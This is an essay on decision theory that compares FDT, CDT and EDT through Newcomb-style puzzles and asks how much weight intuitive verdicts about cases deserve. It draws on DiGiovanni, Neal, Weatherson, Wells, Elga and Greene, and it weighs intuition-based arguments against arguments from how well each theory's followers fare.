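Supporters of FDT often stress that its followers would rarely face the bomb. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a case where they cannot give this reply. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates the agent and wakes her only if it predicts that, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her leg for no benefit. Waking up is very good for her. FDT tells her to cut off her leg thirty years later, even though she is already awake and gains nothing by doing it.

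Almost every FDT agent who wakes up in this world will lose a leg. She also gets to live, while 99.9% of agents who would keep their legs never wake up. If waking is worth W to her and the leg is worth L, FDT compares these two policies:

Cut: 0.999 × (W − L)

Keep: 0.001 × W

Cutting is the better policy as long as the leg is worth less than about 99.9% of her waking life. The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the $1,000, except that nobody benefits from receiving the leg. A supporter of FDT can say that she gives up the leg in exchange for thirty years of life, just as the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 in exchange for rescue from the desert. Anyone who thinks the only reason for the hitchhiker to pay is the cost to the driver, or the promise, will see no reason for her to cut.

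The same essay raises another objection, using a case in which nobody is hurt. Suppose a gene predicts with 99.9% accuracy whether people will take both boxes. One predictor tests for the gene and another simulates the person, and they always make the same predictions, including the same mistakes. FDT recommends two-boxing against the gene test and one-boxing against the simulation. The essay calls this very implausible. If both predictors send a signal, and the first to arrive determines what goes in the box, it surely can't matter which one that is.

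CDT takes both boxes in each case, and plain EDT takes one box in each, so neither has this problem. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the same kind of verdict in an example of MacAskill's, where the predictor goes by whether the agent is Scottish or English. The post argues that two-boxing is correct there because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. Supporters of FDT can hardly say otherwise, because the gene is related to her choice as the lesion is related to smoking, and if FDT counted that sort of correlation, it would imply that she shouldn't smoke.

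## How much weight an intuitive verdict deserves

Critics reject CDT because it recommends defecting against a copy, EDT because it recommends giving up chocolate, and FDT because it recommends taking the box with the bomb. Many of them are more confident that the act is wrong than they are in any explanation of why. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, calls such a judgment a verdict-level intuition, a direct sense that an option is right or wrong, without a stated reason. He argues that these intuitions have no weight of their own. If he is right, people lose much of the evidence they use to compare decision theories.

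### Fitting a theory to cases

People who judge theories by their verdicts are usually following a method called reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls made famous in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats it as standard practice in moral and political philosophy. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes the steps. A person starts with initial judgments, filters them, and proposes principles that account for the ones that remain. If a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either. The process ends when the person no longer feels inclined to revise anything.

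The filter removes judgments that rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* calls the filter undemanding, because many of the judgments that pass it contradict each other.

Suppose someone is confident of four verdicts: smoke in the smoking lesion problem, cooperate with a copy, pay the driver who rescued you from the desert, and take Right in Bomb. FDT gives the first three. CDT matches her only on smoking and Bomb, and plain EDT only on the copy and Bomb. None of the three theories fits all four verdicts, so she has to give up a verdict or look for another theory. If she goes by the number of matches, she should accept FDT, including its verdict that she should take Left in Bomb.

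But philosophers invented many of these cases as counterexamples to a particular theory, so the score depends on how many cases each theory's critics have come up with. If she adds Schwarz's Procreation case and the case of the woman who must cut off her leg, and has the usual reactions to them, FDT matches three verdicts out of six, and CDT and EDT match four each. She could weigh the verdicts by how sure she is of them, but the method has no rule for doing so. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) proposed a formal model of the method and found almost no earlier attempts at one.

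Decision theorists often write as if the correct verdicts were already known. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Briggs, who wrote in 2010 that CDT "yields the right answer" in the smoking lesion problem. Treutlein presented his own puzzle as one where EDT gives the right answer and its rivals fail. Another writer treats it as an axiom that a good theory recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself.

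### Why a verdict might not be a reason

DiGiovanni imagines asking a clever friend why he went to a casino to play a dice game. The friend says it seemed intuitive that he should play. He had never played before, and the rules were too complicated to work out the odds. Because he felt he should play, he put a higher probability on winning. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they adjust a theory until it recommends what they already wanted to do.

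His argument runs as follows:

- What justifies choosing an act is the reasons for it, meaning considerations that make it worth choosing.
- "I should do A" claims only that there are decisive reasons for A.
- So if an intuition that I should do A justifies anything, the justification comes from those reasons.
- A reason can justify an act directly, because calling something a reason does not imply that there is a deeper reason behind it.
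- So intuitions about cases help people to find reasons, but people should then judge the reasons on their own merits.

He objects to the usual form of reflective equilibrium, in which a verdict and a principle support each other, but not to going back and forth between cases and principles to discover reasons. Nor is he simply preferring general principles to particular cases, since he allows a reason to be vague, complicated or specific to one situation, provided it identifies what makes the act worth choosing.

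The third premise is the most open to question. A doctor's recommendation can justify a patient in believing that a drug will work, even though the recommendation isn't what makes it work. In the same way, an intuition that one should cooperate might be evidence that cooperating is rational without being what makes it rational. DiGiovanni accepts this, but says that anyone who uses an intuition as evidence has to show that the intuition is reliable.

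DiGiovanni's companion essay, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, distinguishes intuitions that predict something from intuitions that express a norm. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is a prediction, and it deserves trust because the grandmaster has tested such feelings in thousands of games. Someone who finds it arbitrary to give different probabilities to outcomes she has no information to distinguish is expressing a norm, so he thinks asking about her track record is a category error.

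Suppose someone says it is counterintuitive to push the man off the footbridge. She may mean that her reluctance is evidence of some difference from the ordinary trolley problem that she can't yet describe, in which case it is fair to ask how often such feelings have been right. Or she may mean that pushing him is wrong even if there is no deeper difference. The track record of such feelings is then irrelevant, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to agree with her.

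### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous benefits. In DiGiovanni's version, a stranger stops a woman who is about to give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation and proves beyond doubt that everything he says is true. If she gives him the money instead, he will roll a trillion-sided die, and if it lands on seven, he will turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel that she should refuse.

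Let the donation be worth one life saved, and let U be the value of the utopia, measured in lives saved. The expected values are:

Donate: 1

Pay the mugger: U / 10¹²

She should pay if U is more than a trillion, which it could easily be if a utopia's value grows in proportion to its population. One way to avoid paying is to adopt a bounded utility function, which limits how good any outcome can be, but the limit has to be low enough. If it were a quadrillion lives, paying could still be worth a thousand lives.

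DiGiovanni thinks it is backwards to choose a limit on utility because it gives the desired verdict. A utility function represents how much an agent values various outcomes, and those values are supposed to be her reasons for refusing the mugger. She should ask directly whether a utopia is a trillion times better than saving a life. She could also look for arguments that don't involve muggers. Russell and Isaacs argue that utilities should be bounded because maximising an unbounded utility function violates a form of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent who would prefer one option however some uncertainty turned out should prefer it before she finds out.

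If she finds no good reason to refuse, only the feeling is left. DiGiovanni says he might still refuse in that situation, but would have to admit he was being irrational.

This conclusion depends on what utilities are. On the orthodox view, they are constructed from an agent's preferences between gambles. Her refusal then helps determine her utilities, so they don't have to justify it. It shows that, for her, the utopia is worth less than a trillion lives. DiGiovanni rejects the orthodox view, but someone who accepts it has less reason to think that fitting the utility function to the refusal is backwards.

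### The lesion and the copy

DiGiovanni shares the two intuitions that FDT combines, that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem and cooperate with a copy. His reason for smoking is that making decisions is not about managing the news. His reason for cooperating is that the copy is logically guaranteed to cooperate if and only if he does. But he can't physically cause the copy to do anything, so acting on that guarantee also looks like managing the news. His reasons therefore seem to conflict, although the verdicts are compatible.

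DiGiovanni could decide that managing the news is fine after all, which would support EDT and undermine his verdict about smoking. Or he could say that "he" is the algorithm that both copies run, and so controls what both of them do. FDT's supporters tend to reconcile the two verdicts this way. DiGiovanni is open to it, but he says "It seems like I'm just, well, a human," and he wants a reason to think people are algorithms other than the wish to cooperate.

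He gives two examples of such arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why, if physics fixes both the past and the future, it should be stranger to think we make a difference to the past than to the future. Spohn argues that someone deliberating in front of Newcomb's boxes is discovering what she was committed to all along, and that because this commitment influenced the prediction, even CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider an old view and reach a new conclusion. Whether or not these arguments work, people can assess them without first agreeing about what to do in the puzzles.

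FDT has some intuitive support. The example of the two calculators that both show 7336 is a good reason to think that identical computations must agree, but it doesn't show that an agent should think of herself as the computation. Supporters would add that FDT's followers get more of what they want, but that is a different argument from saying that its verdicts feel right.

### Reasons that nobody can state yet

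A strong intuition may reflect a good reason that nobody has put into words. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen trusts his own judgment in roughly this way. He sets out an argument that we have no idea whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because we cannot weigh the long-term consequences without making arbitrary choices. He can't immediately refute the argument, but he is inclined to reject its conclusion and infer that one of its premises is false.

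DiGiovanni replies that people have little practice in predicting reasons of this kind. They get quick feedback about obvious reasons, which they often find soon after noticing an intuition, but hardly any about reasons that take years to find, and he can't think of many examples of such reasons. He would change his mind if studies showed that some people were good at guessing which of their verdicts would turn out to have good reasons behind them, but nobody who appeals to such verdicts has offered him a track record.

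The history of decision theory has some possible examples of intuitions that came before their justification. Many people insisted on taking both boxes in 1969, years before anyone had worked out CDT, but they could always say why, and only the formal theory was missing. People who wanted to one-box and also smoke had to wait much longer for a theory that endorsed both choices, until Yudkowsky proposed TDT. Someone who thinks that TDT or something like it is correct can count this as an intuition that came forty years before its justification, but a causal theorist would say that TDT rationalizes a mistake.

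So DiGiovanni is right that there is no track record, but there could hardly be one, because nobody can score the predictions without first deciding which theory is true. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, describes a similar dispute about intuitions in general. Robert Cummins thinks we shouldn't trust intuitions because nobody can check them the way astronomers could check Galileo's telescope, by aiming it at distant mountains on Earth and then walking over to look. Ernest Sosa answered that nobody can check perception as a whole either, and that Cummins's standard would lead to scepticism about everything. Weatherson notes that we can at least check sight against touch, while it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that we could check against each other.

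It seems reasonable to let a strong verdict count for something at first, and for less as the search for a reason goes on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good hidden reason exists, and that if it does, ten years of work would have an 80% chance of finding it. After ten years without success, the chance that it exists is:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Although the numbers are invented, confidence should move in the direction they show. Philosophers have been looking for reasons to one-box since 1969, so a one-boxer who still rejects every reason they have offered should be less confident than she could reasonably have been in 1969.

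### Whether principles are any safer

DiGiovanni thinks intuitions about reasons don't need a track record, because they express norms instead of predicting anything. But he concedes in a footnote that for a realist, who believes there are facts about what is rational, expressing a norm is equivalent to predicting one of those facts. People who call a verdict absurd usually seem to mean that it is mistaken, not just that they dislike it. If they are right that there are such facts, we can ask whether intuitions about reasons are reliable, as we can for predictions.

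Some very attractive principles are false. Weatherson's example is the logician Gottlob Frege's Axiom V, a principle about when two concepts apply to exactly the same things. It seems true, but Bertrand Russell found that it leads to a contradiction. Decision theory has an example too. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two intuitively attractive principles, dominance and maximising conditional expected utility. At least one of them needs restricting.

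DiGiovanni's example of a reason that needs no further support is that if one act would certainly cause better consequences than another, one should prefer it. Even this principle favors some decision theories over others. Read literally, it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so certainly causes the agent to be $1,000 richer than taking one would. It also recommends defecting against a copy of oneself. People who find the principle obvious are probably thinking of ordinary choices, and some of them will want to qualify it once they see what it recommends in these cases.

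Philosophers have already qualified dominance in this way. Because of cases like that of the student who decides not to study, they apply it only when the agent's choice doesn't affect which column of the table she is in. So one could say that nobody is entitled to be more confident in any principle, including dominance, than in the verdicts it gives.

DiGiovanni can answer that the student's case corrected the principle by revealing a reason, which is that studying helps him pass. On this view, the feeling that he ought to study added nothing. This answer works for the student because everyone accepts the reason once they hear it. But it does not settle whether the restriction should be about influence or correlation, which is what causal and evidential theorists disagree about. When two reasons both seem compelling and cannot both be right, it is hard to see what people could do except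 examine what each one implies.

### What counterexamples are good for

Weatherson defends judgments about cases only up to a point. His main example is someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time. They take cases like this to refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Weatherson thinks the theory might be correct anyway.

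Weatherson judges philosophical theories by four criteria. Counterexamples count against a theory, and one that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false. A theory should also avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, use concepts that matter elsewhere, and be simple. A theory that does badly on counterexamples can make up for it on the other criteria. Many people give a counterexample less weight if the case is obscure or fantastic, and Weatherson thinks a counterexample does much less damage if the theory's defenders can explain why we would have the intuition even if it were mistaken.

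One of Weatherson's examples concerns decisions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. Weatherson thinks defining a good decision as whatever prospect theory predicts would match our intuitions in more cases than standard expected utility theory does. But the best option would then depend on which outcome a person treats as neutral, and describing the same options differently can change which outcome that is. He thinks this is unacceptable in a theory of good decisions, however well the theory matches our intuitions about cases.

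On this approach, FDT's verdict in Bomb counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. Because the case is so far-fetched, the verdict counts for less than a similar one about an everyday choice would. The lack of a general account of subjunctive dependence also counts against FDT. EDT does well on simplicity, since it needs only probabilities and utilities.

Weatherson's approach relies on there being few simple, important properties that a word like "knows" could refer to, so that the nearest one can be its meaning even if it doesn't quite fit our usage. With "rational", at least two candidates seem close. Having the best expected effects and being the best expected news are both fairly simple, and they coincide for most choices.

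### Ordinary cases and strange ones

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. The cases where the theories disagree are strange ones that people have had little practice judging, and Weatherson says many philosophers discount these cases.

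Horwich therefore rejects CDT for four other reasons. It is relatively complex. It implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. It has an arbitrary bias about time, and it separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope she will do.

Both sides can accept that simplicity matters, though they may disagree about how much. The complaint about time is less likely to persuade anyone. A causal theorist thinks it is not at all arbitrary to treat the past differently, because nobody can influence it. She will also say that we should expect to hope for one act and choose another when the first is bad in itself but a sign of something good.

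### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Another approach is to start with a case people agree about and gradually change it into one that divides them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls the smoking lesion problem relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem far more controversial. *Newcomb's paradox*, a Cambridge University Press book chapter published online in 2016, says that people seem less committed to dominance in Newcomb's problem than in other cases with essentially the same structure. If the structure is the same, people should give the same answer in all these cases.

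Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, builds his August 2026 paper around a series of this kind. He first makes Newcomb's problem realistic. EDT recommends one-boxing even against a mediocre predictor, so the predictor doesn't need to be superhuman. It can sort people by facts such as education and blood pressure, and find out how people in each category usually choose. Groups differ in almost every habit, so they very probably differ in how often they one-box.

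He then moves from the lesion to this version of Newcomb's problem in four steps:

| Case | Why the choice is a sign of the outcome | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion that affects desire | The lesion causes cancer and a craving to smoke | Smoke | Smoke, if she has noticed the craving |
| Lesion that affects the decision rule | The lesion causes cancer and makes people adopt a rule that favours smoking | Smoke | Refrain |
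| Impersonal Newcomb problem | The same things influence her and most other people | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Newcomb's problem with categories | The same things influence her and others in her category | Take both boxes | Take one box |

The change to the decision rule is meant to block the tickle defence. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows the facts, so an agent can't learn from her cravings whether she has the lesion before she decides. Ahmed calls it absurd to suppose that a lesion could work like this, because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. He thinks the agent should still smoke, just as someone who notices that rational people get cancer more often would not try to avoid cancer by behaving irrationally.

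In the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose a woman in Toronto knows that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians would one-box, and thinks the two equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the others:

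P(box full | she one-boxes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, the box has a 0.2 chance of being full if she two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so each two-boxer gets $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

Neal thinks the same reason applies at every step. The choice and the bad outcome are correlated only because they have a common cause that the agent doesn't know enough about. If she knew every detail of it, she would smoke or take both boxes. She would do so whatever the details were, so she should do the same without knowing them.

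### Where people leave the series

If the lesion affects the agent's decision rule, the tickle defence no longer applies, and a defender of EDT can simply say that the agent should refrain from smoking. Neal finds this hard to believe, and imagines offering the agent a test for the lesion before she chooses. She would smoke whatever the result, so paying for the test looks pointless, but he thinks EDT would recommend paying.

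Whether it would depends on what paying is a sign of. Suppose half of everyone has the lesion, which always causes cancer, but only 10% of people who abstain have it. Suppose also that smoking is worth $1,000, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000 and the test costs $10. The expected costs are then:

Abstain without a test: $100,000

Take the test and smoke, if people who pay are like everyone else: $499,010

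Take the test and smoke, if people who pay are like those who abstain: $99,010

EDT recommends paying for the test only if willingness to pay is itself a sign of not having the lesion. Otherwise, it recommends turning down the test even if it is free. Both recommendations look odd. Ahmed replies to a similar argument that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because her act is no longer a sign of anything once she knows. Assuming that this makes no difference presupposes that EDT is wrong.

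Neal suspects that other people would smoke in both lesion cases but take one box in the impersonal Newcomb problem. He attributes this to quasi-magical thinking. With a lesion there are only two possibilities, and both are easy to picture. In a realistic Newcomb problem, the common causes could be genes, religion, books or many other things, so people overlook that two-boxing is better in every case.

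A supporter of FDT may agree with CDT about every case in the series. A forecast based on categories doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, except to the extent that the people in the predictor's data reason as she does. She disagrees with CDT about predictors that model her reasoning, which Neal treats separately. He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, that the agent couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing. So his series leaves out the cases where one-boxing is most appealing.

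Arguments of this kind are useful for locating a disagreement. Someone who smokes but one-boxes has to say which change made the difference, and her answer will often be a reason that others can examine. DiGiovanni recommends using cases in this way. Such arguments are less useful for showing who is right, because one can build a series in the other direction. It could start with cooperating with an exact copy, then replace the copy with a slightly different one, an identical twin, a stranger who went to the same school, and finally a population of typical Torontonians. Anyone who is sure about the exact copy and sees no important change in the series will end up one-boxing in the impersonal problem. The two series lead to opposite verdicts about the same case, so at least one must contain a change that matters.

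A series can also hide a change by spreading it over many steps. No single step from an exact copy to a stranger seems important, but the stranger may have almost nothing in common with the copy.

### Testing a verdict

None of this gives a formula for weighing a verdict, but some verdicts clearly deserve more weight than others, and it helps to ask how realistic the case is. Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem science fiction, but a version with a 70% accurate predictor who knows people's habits is much more realistic. A verdict about that version deserves more weight than one about an infallible alien, because it draws on what we know about people and statistics. Bomb is extremely unrealistic, so a verdict about it deserves less weight.

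It also matters whether people can believe what a case stipulates. An agent facing a 90% accurate predictor may suspect that she is one of the 10% it gets wrong. If the predictor is 99.99% accurate, it is harder for her to think she is an exception, but also harder to believe that such a predictor exists. In Pascal's mugging, readers have to accept that the stranger has proved everything he says. Their reluctance to pay may come from a lifetime of learning not to trust people who make such offers, rather than from the case as described.

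Sometimes the stipulations undermine each other. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, gets only $1,000, and looks foolish. But if she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She is then no longer facing Newcomb's problem, so her story isn't evidence about whether two-boxing is foolish in that problem.

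Finally, one can change the details of a case and see whether the intuition survives. Yablo (2021), in *World Domination*, notes that intuitions shift when someone describes the "same" game differently. The polls on Newcomb's problem also gave very different results when the wording and questions differed. A verdict deserves little trust if it changes with something that no theory treats as relevant, such as the order of the questions.

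Other changes are informative because a theory implies whether they should affect the verdict. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. But EDT still recommends one-boxing at that accuracy, because its expected value is $600,000, against $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one box. A one-boxer who switches to two boxes at 60% can't be relying on EDT's reason, so her original verdict is no evidence for EDT.

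## Whether the better theory is the one whose followers do better

People who can't agree on which choices look rational may still agree on who ends up with more money. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually do, and many of them think this proves that one-boxing is rational, because the purpose of a decision theory is to help people get what they want. Their taunt, "why ain'cha rich?", is based on this argument.

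### The argument from riches

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out two versions of the argument. The simpler one goes:

- In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the highest expected return.
- An act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
- So one-boxing is the only rational choice.

This version of the argument is circular. The expected return on an act, as one-boxers calculate it here, is its expected utility according to EDT. The second premise therefore amounts to EDT, and no causal theorist will accept it.

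The better version starts from a fact and asks what explains it:

- In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT.
- The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
- So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT does not.

Causal theorists accept the first premise, since it follows from the description of the problem, but they reject the second. According to the standard reply, which Gibbard and Harper gave and Lewis endorsed, the predictor reserved the million for people it expected to choose irrationally. One-boxers usually face a full box, but they still leave behind $1,000 they could have taken. Two-boxers usually face an empty box, so $1,000 is the most they could have got, and taking one box would have left them with nothing.

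Greene thinks causal theorists should be careful about saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays anyone it expects to one-box, whatever her reasons, and one that looked for irrationality would create a different problem. If causal theorists are right that one-boxing is irrational, he says, they should accept that rational people end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

### Blue eyes

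Wells defends the causal theorists' reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but nobody predicts the agent's choice. Yesterday a highly reliable observer looked at the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, faces this problem every month and always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000, and Green nearly always gets $1,000.

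Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box in Bluecomb and that other people tend to take two. Then followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing will be richer, on average, than followers of a theory that recommends two-boxing. The earlier reasoning would therefore wrongly imply that the one-boxing theory gives better advice. Blue is rich because of his eyes, and by taking one box he gives up $1,000 a month for nothing. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice.

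Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property often get a chance to win a million, and people without it rarely do. He thinks this explains why one-boxers are rich, just as eye colour explains why Blue is rich.

Bluecomb does show that a gap in wealth is not enough, and that we also have to know whether following the theory made people rich. If Blue switched to a theory that recommends taking both boxes, his eyes would stay blue and he would make an extra $1,000 a month. But a one-boxer who switched theories before the brain scan would probably lose the million, because whatever the scanner looks for has to be closely tied to how she will choose.

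### Electric shocks

Elga's *Newcomb University* makes the causal theorist's reply sound much less comfortable. Professor Causey works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each one scans the brain of anybody who approaches, forecasts whether that person will touch it, and then irrevocably selects one of two programs:

| | Forecast: touch | Forecast: no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Do not touch | Severe shock | Nothing |
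| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |

Touching the outlet is better in both columns, so Causey sticks his finger into every outlet he passes. The scanners are very accurate, and he gets a shock each time, so nobody has ever heard the melody. When a visitor asks him why he does this, he says he is trying to get fewer shocks.

Causey can defend himself as the two-boxer did. By the time he reaches an outlet, the outcomes typically open to someone like him all involve a shock, and he chooses the milder one. He might have done better to become someone who leaves outlets alone, but a causal theorist can agree with that.

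In the next scene, the visitor meets Professor Evidentia, an evidential theorist who wants to spare people pain and is about to fire a stun gun at the visitor. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. So if Evidentia fires, the visitor will almost certainly get only one shock in total, and if Evidentia refrains, the visitor has almost certainly had twenty. The visitor remembers whether she got any shocks and offers to tell Evidentia. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that too.

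The visitor concludes that both professors are irrational. Elga thinks she can't be right, because the two situations have the same structure. Anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should therefore also think Evidentia should fire. He suspects that readers don't quite believe the stipulations, and imagine that the outlets might be ordinary and the device just a smoke detector. In his view, a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting. The shocks therefore make the argument from riches more vivid but add little else to it.

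### The same chances for everyone

Wells thinks we can learn something from who does better, as long as everyone had the same opportunities. In his simplest example, a box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average. Dudley pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. Both face the same odds, so Dudley does worse only because of his own choices.

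Wells adds a predictor and a light, which give an EDT agent a reason to pay for a box that she can have for free. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box. The light goes on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecasts that she will take the box for free. It stays off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor forecasts that she will pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. She can look at the light for free before she chooses, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

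Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that she looks and finds the light on. If she pays for the box, the forecast must have been that she would pay, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. So she can expect $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it holds the invoice, and she can expect 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning applies when the light is off:

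| EDT's expected return | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average, as Dudley does. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, for an average gain of $1,000. An FDT agent should do the same, because the contents of the box depend on a coin, not on the agent's decision function.

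Wells concludes that this argument from riches, unlike the original one, is sound and counts against EDT. It is harder to answer than the original. An evidential theorist can't complain that the predictor favoured other people, since the predictor had no influence on what was in the box. She also can't say that Wells is using a causal theorist's standard, because before the agent looks at the light, EDT itself ranks looking and then taking the box for free above paying the fee. The agent pays only because she knows she won't stick to the better plan. An agent who carried out whichever plan EDT ranked highest at the start would not lose money, so an evidential theorist could respond by evaluating plans, as in the evidential version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory.

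### Greene's experiments

Greene wants to make this comparison more systematic. Decision theorists usually justify a theory by deriving it from axioms that seem true. He thinks they should instead test theories the way pharmacologists test drugs, by finding out their effects.

He takes the idea from Schelling's work on games. Suppose two people in separate rooms must each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one. Standard game theory gives neither player a reason to prefer heads to tails, and players who choose at random will match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match more often than random choosers do. Schelling thought the players needed some rule to do better than chance, and that the best rule they could find was rational "whatever its rationalization".

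In an experiment, the experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and keeps other influences constant to see how the change affects another thing, the dependent variable. In a drug trial, the independent variable is the treatment and the dependent variable is the patient's health. In a test of a decision theory, the dependent variable is how much the agent gets of whatever she values. Such tests are thought experiments, so the tester works out the results from the description of the problem.

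Greene has to deal with an obvious difficulty. What it is rational for someone to do depends on what she believes, and her beliefs may be false. Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem says only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Nothing follows from this about who gets rich, since she may be wrong to be confident. Greene's procedure therefore has three steps:

1. Describe everything the agent believes that matters to the decision, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what causes what.
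2. Construct an idealised version of the problem in which these beliefs are accurate. If she thinks something has a 90% chance of happening, it really does have a 90% chance.
3. Work out the average payoff for each act or each theory in this version.

He points out that decision theorists already do something like this whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer. He is optimistic that the second step is usually possible, but his argument doesn't require it to be possible for every problem. Being unable to construct an idealised version of some strange case is no reason to ignore the results in cases where we can.

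### What to vary

The results depend on which variable the tester changes. If she changes the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the forecast, she finds that taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The result is the same when the boxes are transparent.

Now suppose she varies the decision theory, giving different agents different theories before the predictor examines them and keeping constant everything that the theory doesn't cause. The forecast now varies too, because an accurate predictor will make different forecasts about agents with different theories. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1,000,000, and those whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get $1,000. The same pattern holds with transparent boxes, where both CDT and EDT agents tend to end up poor.

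An evidential theorist could run a third experiment that compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers without controlling for the forecast. This would measure a correlation instead of an effect, but she thinks correlations are what matter.

| What the tester varies | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, measuring its effects | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Smoke |
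| The act, measuring correlations | Take one box | Take both boxes | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The decision theory, measuring its effects | Take one box | Take one box | Smoke |

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. So in the idealised version, the same share of people develop it whatever theory they follow, and changing the act or the theory changes only how much pleasure they get from smoking. Greene thinks this is a better reason to smoke than the feeling that smoking is obviously right. The experiment also works for Neal's version of the case, where the lesion makes people adopt a rule that favours smoking, because a tester who assigns the rules herself breaks the link between rule and lesion. Random assignment in a drug trial similarly prevents sicker patients from all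 choosing the same drug.

On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that only effects matter. Greene thinks they disagree about whether to study the effects of acts or of theories, and that presenting this as a dispute between two kinds of expected utility is a distraction.

Some problems are easier to test by comparing theories than by comparing acts. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for her there. The more she leans towards one city, the more likely it is that going to the other would save her, so Greene doubts that there is a stable experiment on acts. An experiment on theories is simple, because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow. If agents can also pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose the city, half of those who pay survive, so the best theories recommend paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that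 a CDT agent would refuse. When she evaluates going to a city, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she acts as if she had at least an even chance of surviving without the coin.

Greene thinks we should vary theories when we want to know which acts are rational, because it would be odd if being rational stopped people from getting what they want, as false beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can. Greene had already argued in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that rationality is a kind of reliability in producing whatever one values, given one's beliefs. If so, rational people should tend to do better than irrational people once we allow for differences in how accurate their beliefs are.

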